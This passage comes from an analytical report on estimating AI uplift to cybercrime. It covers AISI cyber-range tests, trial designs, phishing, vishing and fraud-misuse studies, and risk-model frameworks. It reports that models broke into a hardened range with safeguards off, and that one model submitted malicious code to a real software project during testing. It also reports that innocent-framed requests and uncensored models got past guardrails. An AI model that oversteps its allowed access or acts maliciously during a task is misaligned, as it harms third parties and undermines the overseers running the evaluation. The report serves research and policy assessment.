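| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Same network | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview (reported May 2026) | Same network | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Same network | 17 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
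| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 11 finished runs, median cost $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | Completed in all 12 runs, median cost $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts. The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), in which the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 still matters for estimating criminal use because its developer planned to release the weights. It got further on average than Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, although the two tests may have allowed different amounts of computing. If the difference is real, criminals may have had to wait only a few months for a downloadable model that could solve RAND's challenges.

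Zero Energy is a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how both models took control of it without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The range took five months to build. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

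No human team was watching the network, though it had automated protection. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models effectively started with a foothold in the network, and that AISI's next version will test attacks from inside and outside separately. That change would help an assessor a great deal, because criminals can already buy a foothold from initial access brokers. An agent that can only move around once inside would complement brokers, while one that can also break in would compete with them.

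AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also didn't publish how long a person would need to complete Zero Energy, so we can't directly compare the agent's $168 cost with the cost of human labour. At the wages of Conti's main team, $168 would buy about 15 hours of work. If a skilled criminal would need 150 hours, the agent would cost about a tenth as much. If they would need only 15, the costs would be about the same, and the agent's main advantage would be that the attacker doesn't have to find and trust that person.

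### A trial with a market arm

RAND's control group went without AI, and that of Che and colleagues had only the internet. To measure uplift against the market baseline, a trial also needs a group that can go shopping. Researchers would assign participants at random to one of three arms, each with web search:

| Arm | What participants can spend their budget on |
|---|---|
| Web | Nothing |
| AI | An agent without refusals, and the computing it uses |
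| Market | Simulated malware kits, crypters, stolen logins and hired help |

Participants in the AI and market arms get the same budget and can keep whatever they don't spend, so they have a reason to care about prices. The market arm uses a catalogue based on current criminal prices, gathered as described earlier. The kits it lists work only on the test network, and the "hired programmers" are research staff who answer messages after a realistic delay and charge for their time.

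The main result is the difference between the AI and market arms. The difference between the market and web arms is a useful check on the catalogue, because if the catalogue doesn't help anyone, either its products are unrealistic or participants can't use them. With enough money, researchers could add a fourth arm whose participants may buy both AI and goods from the catalogue, since real offenders can use both.

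A market arm also reduces what Paskov and colleagues call expectancy effects. Participants know whether they have AI, and those without it may try less hard because they feel disadvantaged. Participants with $300 to spend on hacking tools have less reason to feel that way.

Researchers have to keep AI out of the other two arms. The biology trial gave everyone a study laptop and blocked AI on the laptop and the network. Participants could read online forums but not post questions. Banning questions is a reasonable precaution in biology, but in cybercrime asking another person for help is one of the main alternatives to a chatbot, so the market arm should let participants do this through the catalogue.

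#### Participants who resemble offenders

Results from computing students don't necessarily apply to ransomware affiliates. A trial should recruit separate sets of participants to represent novices, working criminals and skilled groups, and give each the resources its real counterpart has. Novices might get $300 and a catalogue they haven't seen before. Junior system administrators could stand in for working criminals, with $3,000, some tools they have practised with and a supplier who never cheats them. Professional security testers could represent skilled groups, with a small staff to direct.

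Qualifications are a rough guide to skill. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* found that people with a well-known hacking certificate got further in a two-day experiment than those without it. Scores on a skills test correlated with progress at 0.344, so they explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. Assigning people at random within each skill level is therefore safer than relying on chance to balance the arms.

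Every participant in the biology trial had four hours of AI training before being assigned to work with or without AI. This keeps inexperience from hiding what the model can do, but trained participants may do better than typical offenders. A short survey of earlier AI use would let researchers check whether the gain from AI depended on experience.

#### Defenders who respond

An agent may break into a network quickly but make so much noise that any competent security team would notice. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and the results depend on how good the defenders are. To keep the comparison fair, the same defending teams should face participants from every arm without knowing which arm each participant is in. The defenders should also have the AI tools that real defenders use.

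*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests between AI agents whose scoring system could be used in a trial. Attackers earn separate points for getting in, taking over a user's account and gaining higher privileges. Defenders earn points for preventing intrusions and keeping their services running, so they can't win by switching everything off.

#### Outcomes at each step

A trial should record whether participants completed each step, how long it took, what it cost and whether the defenders noticed. It should also record what participants did after a refusal or a failed purchase. Recording each step avoids the floor effect and shows whether AI helped with the limiting step or with one that was already easy. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

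Participants should also be able to attack more than one target. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools "provide no new capability" beyond what typical attackers could already get. They affected the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. A trial with a single target and a generous time limit could find that both arms succeeded equally often, and miss that one of them could have attacked five more companies in the same week.

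#### Keeping up with new models

RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published the results in May, when the chatbots it had tested were already out of date. A model's name may also not identify which version participants used. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview within weeks of its first tests, and that version was the first to complete both of the older ranges. Researchers should use the same version throughout a trial, or at least record which version each participant used.

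Researchers could also run the web and market arms once, since these should change more slowly than AI does, and add a small AI arm whenever an important model appears. This loses some of the protection that randomisation gives, because people who volunteer later may be different. Researchers could check whether the comparison still holds by recruiting a few new participants for the older arms each time.

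### How many participants a market arm needs

Comparing AI with the market takes a larger trial than comparing it with web search, because the difference is likely to be smaller. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of people in each arm is

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If 60 per cent of the AI arm succeeds, the trial needs:

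| Success rate without AI | Difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 points | 20 |
| 45% | 15 points | 170 |
| 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 58% | 2 points | about 9,500 |

The difference appears squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting. If nobody would change a policy over a gain of less than 10 percentage points, a trial with 385 people per arm is large enough. If AI and the market turn out to be equally good, such a trial could still rule out a gain of more than about seven points.

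Including defenders raises the number of participants needed further, because the results of participants who face the same team aren't fully independent. A strong team might stop all of them. If each team faces ten participants and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45 times as many participants. A trial with three arms of 385 would then need about 1,675 people, or 1,970 if 15 per cent drop out.

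Few research groups could afford a trial that large, but the arms don't need to be the same size. The web arm is there to detect a large difference, so 50 people would probably be enough. With 385 in each of the other two arms, the total falls to about 1,400, including the allowances for defenders and dropouts.

Scoring progress by step can reduce the required sample even more. Suppose an attack has ten steps and participants' scores have a standard deviation of three. Detecting an average gain of one step takes 2 × 7.84 × 3² / 1² ≈ 141 people per arm before those allowances, instead of 385. Step scores measure crime less directly, so the steps should be ones an attacker needs to complete.

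### Can researchers imitate a criminal market?

One objection to the market arm is that a catalogue can't reproduce fraud or mistrust. Real buyers may spend weeks finding a seller, worry that the seller is a police officer, and lose their money anyway. Participants spending a university's money know that the worst outcome is a smaller payment. If the simulated market is easier and safer than the real one, the trial will overstate how good criminals' existing options are, and so understate how useful AI is.

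Researchers can build some of the fraud in by having a proportion of sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Nobody knows the right proportion, but they can try several and see when the answer changes. In the following example, a participant has $300, a genuine kit works 70 per cent of the time, and each purchase is independent of the last:

| Sellers who cheat | Success with a $100 kit (up to three tries) | Success with a $300 kit (one try) |
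|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 70% |
| 30% | 87% | 49% |
| 60% | 63% | 28% |
| 80% | 36% | 14% |

If 60 per cent of people succeed with AI, AI beats the cheap kit only when more than about 62 per cent of sellers cheat, and the expensive kit when more than 14 per cent do. An assessor who could establish only that between a third and a half of sellers were frauds could therefore conclude that AI beats the expensive kit but not the cheap one. The result for the cheap kit is less certain for complete newcomers, because experienced members of the crypter forum described earlier thought that most sellers were scammers or did poor work.

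Trust is harder to simulate in a trial than fraud because it takes time to build and depends on a person's reputation. But the web arm and an honest catalogue can approximate the two extremes. A newcomer whom no seller will deal with is in much the same position as someone in the web arm, while an established criminal with reliable suppliers is closer to someone buying from an honest catalogue. If AI gives a large advantage over web search but little over the catalogue, it mainly helps people who can't get into the market.

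The AI arm can also be unrealistically easy. Participants who are given a working, unrestricted agent don't have to find a jailbreak or risk a ban or a fraudulent reseller. If participants in the other arm had to deal with a realistic market, the trial would exaggerate uplift. Researchers should either give both arms similar obstacles or remove the obstacles from both and describe the result as a comparison of the products alone.

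A simulated catalogue works best for standard goods such as malware kits and crypters, which a buyer can judge by whether they work. It is a much less convincing substitute for a long-term partner who could later betray the offender. Researchers could leave such partners out of the trial and estimate their effect from court records and interviews.

### Ethical limits

Some ways of making a trial more realistic are unacceptable. Researchers shouldn't buy kits from criminals for participants to use, because the money would fund crime, and they can't ask people to attack real victims. Recruiting active offenders would give better evidence about them but could train them. Most trials will have to use substitutes, such as harmless imitations of malware that can't run outside the test network.

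Teaching even these 400 novices to run an attack agent is risky, particularly if the agent has no guardrails. The biology trial let participants use the models only on its laptops and during study hours. A hacking trial could copy those rules and use flaws invented for the test, so that the exact attack wouldn't work anywhere else.

The trial also needs to keep its AI agents contained. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of seven models, with internet access left on to match what a capable human attacker could use. One model submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI found no harm from this, but a trial with hundreds of inexperienced users would create many more chances for such an accident. Letting agents read a stored copy of the web, but not send anything out, would keep most of the realism.

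Publishing the results involves another compromise. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers expected never to be published for commercial or security reasons. Withholding the details of an attack is sensible, but outsiders can't judge a claim about uplift without knowing who took part, what the control group could use and how many people succeeded in each group. Researchers can release all of that without explaining how to carry out the attack.

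## Checking the steps that involve no malware writing

A test of hacking covers only part of most cybercrimes. Offenders also have to persuade victims, deal with them after the attack and turn what they steal into money, and a malware kit does none of this. AI could add a lot to cybercrime through these steps even if its code were no better than what criminals can already rent. For each step, an assessor needs to know what was scarce before AI, what criminals could already hire, what a model changes and how to measure the change.

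### Persuading people by email

Phishers used to have to choose between cheap emails and effective ones. A template from a rented kit costs almost nothing per recipient, but few people fall for it. An email written for one person works better, but somebody has to research that person first, and criminals were short of people with the time and skill to do it.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI removes this choice. The researchers emailed 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its phishing training. For about 3,300 of them, software looked up the address on the web, and small open-weight models summarised the results and wrote a personal email. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, taking about seven minutes each.

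| Email | Recipients who clicked | Cost of writing each email |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | Almost nothing |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | Almost nothing |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | Under $0.03 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | Seven minutes, or $1.28 at Conti's wages |

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Part of that gain came from differences between the recipients, because the software could personalise emails only for people with some public information, and most recipients of the generic emails had none. About 600 people with public information did get a generic email, and they clicked on roughly 5 per cent of the human-written ones and 7 per cent of the AI-written ones. Compared with this group, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by 1.5 to 2.1, which is still a large increase for a cost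 of three cents.

A skilled writer is still better than AI for a short list of valuable targets. For 100 people, writing by hand costs $128 and brings 24 clicks, while AI costs $3 and brings ten, so the writer is worth hiring if a click is worth more than about $9. For 100,000 people, writing by hand would take one person nearly six years. AI therefore adds most to crimes with many low-value targets.

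*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial with 101 participants. AI and human experts each got 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 12 per cent for a control email. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for either could be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent.

The topic of an email can matter more than who wrote it. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 17.6 per cent of recipients clicked on an AI-written email about a timely topic, but only 0.5 per cent clicked on one about a common topic. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 37.3 per cent clicked on an email threatening students' course registration, compared with an average of 13.3 per cent for all the emails. A fair trial should therefore have the human and the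 model write about the same topics. It should also count the passwords people enter, because only 6.6 per cent of those sent the timely email in the 2024 study entered any information.

### Long conversations and phone calls

Romance scams take weeks of messages, so they need a lot of labour. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in South-East Asia where gangs run these scams, often with trafficked workers. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff followed scripts to find victims and build their trust.

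All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish messages, draft replies and translate into languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. But AI hadn't replaced the workers, because forced labour still cost less than paying for a model to hold the conversations. AI helped gangs most with translation, since they no longer needed a speaker of each victim's language.

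An assessor could measure the effect of translation by comparing countries. Suppose reported losses rose by 60 per cent in a country whose language few fraudsters speak, and by 20 per cent in a similar country whose language many of them speak. The first country's losses would be a third higher than if they had also risen by 20 per cent (1.6 / 1.2 = 1.33). Translation would be a likely cause, though the assessor would have to rule out changes in how people report fraud.

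Gressel and colleagues also ran a trial in which 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten installed the agent's app and four installed the human's. However, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps.

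*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with more experienced people, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them 5.9 points more. This is the closest published comparison with hired persuaders, but it tested honest arguments in text, and fraud also requires the victim to believe a false identity.

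Criminals automated the dialling in phone fraud long ago, but a person still had to talk to whoever answered. ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026) points out that ordinary telephone equipment can ring a thousand numbers at once, and that this only finds the few people who pick up and stay on the line.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), an AI system phoned 240 volunteers who played employees of an invented company. It got sensitive information from 52 per cent of them, at a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success. No human callers took part, so the trial doesn't show whether AI beats a call centre. If a call lasts five minutes and half succeed, a person spends ten minutes on each success. That would cost $1.83 at $11 an hour, which is more than the AI cost in 2024, but only 33 cents at $2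 an hour, which is less. Models have become cheaper and better since, and the comparison needs repeating with experienced callers and people who haven't agreed to play a part.

For now, much of the trade seems to use AI to help workers. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a talk by Eric Huber of TD Bank, who showed software that clones voices and suggests replies for scammers to send. Huber stressed that such tools help a person carry out the scam rather than automate it.

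### Exploiting known flaws

Once somebody discloses a software flaw, attackers need working attack code before most targets install the fix. Much of this code is free to download, and brokers sell more, but some flaws have none available. According to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, a third of the flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial attack code by January 2026.

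AI has greatly increased the number of newly recorded flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 between January and 13 November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Over the same period, VulnCheck listed 1,363 flaws as exploited, about 1.4 per cent of the number published.

That percentage has stayed steady during 2026, but the same 1.4 per cent of a doubled total is twice as many flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. If VulnCheck counted the same way in November, the rate since July has been nearly 200 a month. The company may also have added older cases, so an assessor should check for this before relying on the higher rate.

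The percentage has another problem. More organisations can now issue the identification numbers that flaws receive, so the number of recorded flaws would have grown even if nobody had found any more. The makers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks on software flaws, refuse to divide one count by the other for this reason. The number of exploited flaws is the better one to watch, and three sources agree that it has been rising more slowly than the number published:

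| Source | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, October 2026, compared with a year earlier | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | monthly number doubled | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

The Talos figures come from Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and Google's from Greig (2026), in *Google*.

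Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws also depend on the method. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, a measure that includes flaws that sat unused for years. Cornelißen cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that 88 per cent of attacks using public demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure leaves out every flaw without public code. Mandiant, Google's security firm, counts from the release of a fix. Its estimate, reproduced by the security company Zafran, is negative, which means that attacks began, on average, before a fix was available.

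Even the fall in the median from 120 to 80 days may be due to a rise in the number of new flaws rather than faster attackers. When many more flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be new too, which lowers the median. A fairer test is to count the flaws that attackers exploit within a month of publication. Garrity found about 200 in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

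Google's data run until August and suggest more of an effect. Its researchers attribute the rise mainly to quick attacks on flaws that were already public. They also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study fixes and exploit serious flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, followed by five more groups within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may find AI more useful for exploiting known flaws than for discovering new ones.

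AI may also be making free attack code harder to use. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) finds that fake AI-written attack code is now common for prominent software flaws, and that many pages offering code contain none. An offender who used to download working code may now spend hours sorting through fakes, which would make a private model that writes and tests its own code more useful. To measure that advantage, researchers could take a random sample of recent flaws, record how much time and money an AI agent needs to produce a working attack on each in a closed laboratory, and compare this with the time and money needed to find or buy the code.

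### Sorting stolen data and negotiating

A gang that copies a million files from a company has to find the ones someone would pay for. Criminals could already hire people to read them, but reading an unfamiliar company's accounts in a foreign language takes time. No published trial has tested AI on stolen files, but the Czybik study timed a similar job, finding useful details in ordinary text. The models took 30 hours to read web pages and write profiles of 4,010 people, at a cost of about 1.5 cents per person. The human researcher spent five minutes on each person, which would cost 92 cents at Conti's wages, or about 60 times as much.

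Coveware found that victims have become less willing to pay merely to keep data private, so making it sixty times cheaper to read stolen files doesn't bring in sixty times as much money. AI would help criminals most if it found something that changed a victim's mind, such as an insurance policy showing how much the company can afford. Researchers could hide a few such documents in a large set of invented company files and measure how many a model and a hired reader each find for the same money.

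Negotiation is the step with the least evidence. Ransomware groups already supply a channel for talking to victims, and reports that an agent has conducted a negotiation don't show that it got a better result. If a negotiation takes ten hours at $11 an hour, replacing the negotiator saves $110, while raising an average ransom that may be worth $100,000 by 5 per cent would bring in $5,000. An assessor should therefore measure the final payment, perhaps by having professional negotiators bargain for invented companies against either a model or an experienced person, without knowing which they face.

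### Identity checks, mules and laundering

As described earlier, a shortage of money mules limits how much thieves can steal. Thieves could use accounts in false names instead of recruiting mules, so AI might raise this limit by getting fake customers past a bank's identity checks.

SmarterArticles describes a kit that fraud rings in Nigeria used for this purpose. The kit forges pictures of a person holding an identity document and adds false location data. This is good evidence that such products exist and that criminals use them, but SmarterArticles does not report how often the products work or how long the accounts last.

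Suppose that each forged application costs $1 and 2 per cent succeed, so each account costs $50. If the bank freezes half of the accounts before any money leaves, a usable one costs $100. A money mule who kept 10 per cent of a $5,000 transfer would cost $500. But if the bank's checks improved and only 0.2 per cent of applications succeeded, a usable account would cost $1,000 and the mule would be cheaper. Banks could measure the rate of usable accounts by sending forged applications to their own systems and recording how many accounts remain usable long enough for somebody to withdraw money, because counting every account opened would exaggerate the threat.

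Laundering depends on people who could keep the money for themselves. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that senior staff handled the final extraction of money and the laundering because these jobs were too important to automate. The interviews ended in 2025, and gangs may come to trust AI agents more. But a model can't easily provide the bank, company or reputation that a laundering partner brings.

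### AISI's fraud tests

The most systematic test of AI across a whole fraud is AISI's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. They divided each into six stages, from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. At each stage they asked the model a question and a follow-up, making 12 requests to cover one crime. One version of the requests stated the criminal purpose openly and another gave an innocent reason.

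Another model graded the answers on two six-point scales that the experts helped write. "Actionability" measured whether the answer was ready to use. A score of 2 meant generic information, 3 a draft that needed work, and 4 material a fraudster could use immediately. "Information access" measured whether the answer was better than an ordinary web search. The model's scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts, though on actionability the experts agreed with each other slightly more.

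Of 20,088 answers from 14 models, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2 for actionability, and 67.5 per cent scored 1 or 2 for information access. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave limited help to anyone who didn't make a serious effort to get round the guardrails. Innocent-sounding requests raised the actionability score by 0.86 points on average, while the simple jailbreaks the researchers tried made almost no difference.

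Uncensored models helped much more, and 22.5 per cent of their answers scored at least 4. When requests sounded innocent, a small uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had a predicted average score of 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. The scores therefore mostly reflect willingness to help and are a poor measure of how persuasive or skilful a model could be.

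The overall average also understates what a determined offender can get, because the offender can choose a better model and try more than once. If each answer from an uncensored model independently had a 22.5 per cent chance of being ready to use, five attempts would produce at least one usable answer 72 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated answers to the same question tend to share the same faults.

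The framework tests only text, although much AI-assisted fraud uses fake images, voices and video. It also sends the same requests however the model replies, and relies on experts' judgement of what a web search would have found. None of its six stages covers moving the money. To add a market baseline, researchers could apply the same scales to the scripts and phishing kits that fraudsters already use. If a typical script from a scam compound scored 4, an uncensored model that averaged 3.26 would add little for anyone who already had such a script.

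### How far AI relaxes each step

In the ranking below, grade A evidence comes from a large field trial with a relevant comparison, grade B from a small trial or consistent field data, grade C from a few reports or a laboratory study without a human comparison, and grade D mostly from inference.

| Rank | Step | What AI changes | What still limits criminals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personalising emails | Up to about twice the clicks for three cents each | Spam filters | A |
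| 2 | Working in other languages | One worker can write in many | Finding willing victims | B |
| 3 | Sorting stolen data | Much cheaper reading | Whether victims pay for secrecy | D |
| 4 | Long conversations | Possibly more trust, but forced labour was cheaper in 2025 | Running costs | B |
| 5 | Exploiting known flaws | Probably quicker attack code | Finding exposed targets that matter | B |
| 6 | Phone calls | Replaces callers on ordinary wages | Warned and suspicious victims | C |
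| 7 | Passing identity checks | Cheaper forgeries | Account monitoring | C |
| 8 | Negotiating ransoms | Saves a little labour | The victim's backups and advisers | D |
| 9 | Recruiting mules and laundering | Little so far | Trust | C |

Sorting data has the least certain position among the steps ranked near the top, because a single trial with realistic files could move it several places. The ranking covers how much easier each step has become, and that change matters most when the step limits the crime.

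### Victims, filters and defenders

The number of victims grows more slowly than the number of attempts, because gangs compete for the same people. If 500 people in a town would fall for a scam and each campaign catches half of those who remain, the first catches 250 and the second only 125. Warnings reduce the number of victims further. In the trial of automated calls, 77 per cent of people given no warning gave away information, compared with 33 per cent of those given the clearest warning.

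Spam filters could change the phishing results in either direction. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's filter to let all their emails through. Suppose instead that a filter lets through 1 per cent of generic emails and 5 per cent of personalised ones, and that 5 per cent and 10 per cent of recipients, respectively, then click. From 10,000 emails of each kind, the criminal gets five clicks from the generic ones and 50 from the personalised ones. But if the filter recognised the personalised emails as AI-written and let only 0.5 per cent through, they would also get just five clicks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, notes that these emails contain fewer of the language mistakes that used to give phishing away, so filters need other clues.

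Defenders can use the same models. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina) describes bots that pose as victims and have held 2.5 million conversations with scammers. Seventeen years spread over that many conversations is about three and a half minutes each, and if a scammer's time is worth $2 an hour, the total loss is only around $300,000. The bots will also do less damage if scammers automate their side, because the bots will then be wasting a machine's time.

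Talos expects the surge in software flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. However, a fix only protects organisations that install it, and Tenable (2026) finds that organisations are taking longer to fix flaws that attackers already exploit. Attackers can also use each published fix to locate the flaw, so finding flaws faster may help them in the short run.

### Whether code is the wrong thing to watch

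Much of this evidence supports the view that evaluators pay too much attention to code. The best-measured gains are in writing to strangers, and most fraud workers spend their days in conversation. Tests and guardrails that cover only malware miss this kind of work. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them because each message looked like ordinary friendliness.

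Exploiting software flaws could matter more than everything else, because one flaw can expose thousands of organisations at once, while a scammer has to win over each victim. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a more careful gang might have succeeded.

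The disagreement depends on why attackers leave almost 99 per cent of recorded flaws alone. If attack code was too expensive to write, cheap AI could let attackers exploit many more of them, with each extra percentage point of recorded flaws adding about a thousand exploited flaws a year. If most flaws are in obscure software or are useless to criminals, cheaper code will change little.

So far the evidence slightly favours the second explanation. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as for other flaws. Of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release, attackers had exploited one by the day of release. But both figures describe flaws that defenders found first, and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

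An assessor can test this by extending the laboratory exercise described above to count, for each flaw that an agent learns to exploit cheaply, how many organisations worth robbing are still exposed to it. If the count is usually close to zero, writing to strangers deserves more attention than writing code. If it is often in the hundreds, a gang could soon hold more stolen data than its staff could read. The number of those victims it could extort would then depend on cheap sorting, which looks like a minor convenience today.

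## Turning measurements into an estimate of extra crime

An assessor can't work out how much more of a crime to expect just from knowing that AI makes one step of it cheaper. Two published methods are meant to help with this estimate. Google DeepMind's method tracks how AI changes the cost of an attack. The other, from a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimates yearly losses from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI.

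### A price index for cyberattacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed tracking the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of shopping. If AI made the basket much cheaper, more people could afford to attack.

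To choose attacks for the basket, they studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's security teams. They picked seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service, two ways of attacking websites, intercepting traffic between two computers, and exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. They divided each type into phases, from researching the target to stealing or destroying something.

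They then looked for the phases that took the most work and money. Ten of Google's offensive security experts considered 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, they estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google specialist of average skill would need to repeat it without AI. Any phase that took at least 10 per cent of the total counted as a bottleneck. Weaponisation, which includes preparing the malware, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36 per cent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 per cent.

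Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues picked 50 private hacking challenges that tested the skills behind these bottlenecks, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11, including six of the ten easiest and one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40 per cent of the tests on avoiding detection and 30 per cent of those on developing malware, but only 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws. It often failed because it mistyped a command or kept trying small variations on an idea that didn't work. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

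Those scores are now out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even that faster trend. Later models completed Zero Energy, the AISI range described earlier.

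The method has held up better than the scores, but it needs different prices. Rodriguez and colleagues valued labour at $500,000 a year, so the average weaponisation phase, about five months' work, cost $206,700. At the wages of Conti's main team, it would cost roughly $9,300. Using a lower wage for every phase wouldn't change which phases take the largest share of the total, but letting the attacker buy or rent tools would. If a criminal could rent malware for a tenth of what it cost to make, weaponisation would fall from 36 to 5 per cent of the total and no longer count as a bottleneck.

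The same problem would affect the index. Suppose the basket contains 90 phishing campaigns at $100 each and ten malware campaigns at $2,000 each, for a total of $29,000. If AI cuts the cost of a phishing campaign to $90 and a malware campaign to $800, the basket costs $16,100 and the index falls from 100 to 56. But if criminals could already rent everything needed for a malware campaign for $500, the basket cost only $14,000 before AI. They would ignore the $800 AI version, and the index would fall only to 94.

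Rodriguez and colleagues report success rates and a chart of the phases that AI might make cheaper, but they haven't published such an index. To turn a success rate into a price, they would need to know what each attempt cost and what the attacker would otherwise have paid. They also selected the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and states carried out several of them, so the costs of attacks like Stuxnet are a poor guide to the costs of ordinary crimes such as stealing a small business's passwords.

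### Nine risk models

Murray and colleagues, the SaferAI-led team, went beyond costs to estimate losses. They used the four-part calculation from the first section: number of offenders, attacks per offender, chance of success and harm per success. In the first of their nine scenarios, an amateur breaks into a company's email and redirects an invoice. Others cover data theft with bought logins, an initial access broker, denial-of-service attacks, and ransomware against small and large firms. In the last three, states sabotage a small electricity network, sabotage a large one, or spy on a weapons manufacturer.

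For each scenario, the researchers started from a baseline without AI. They split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. They then asked how each number in the baseline would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

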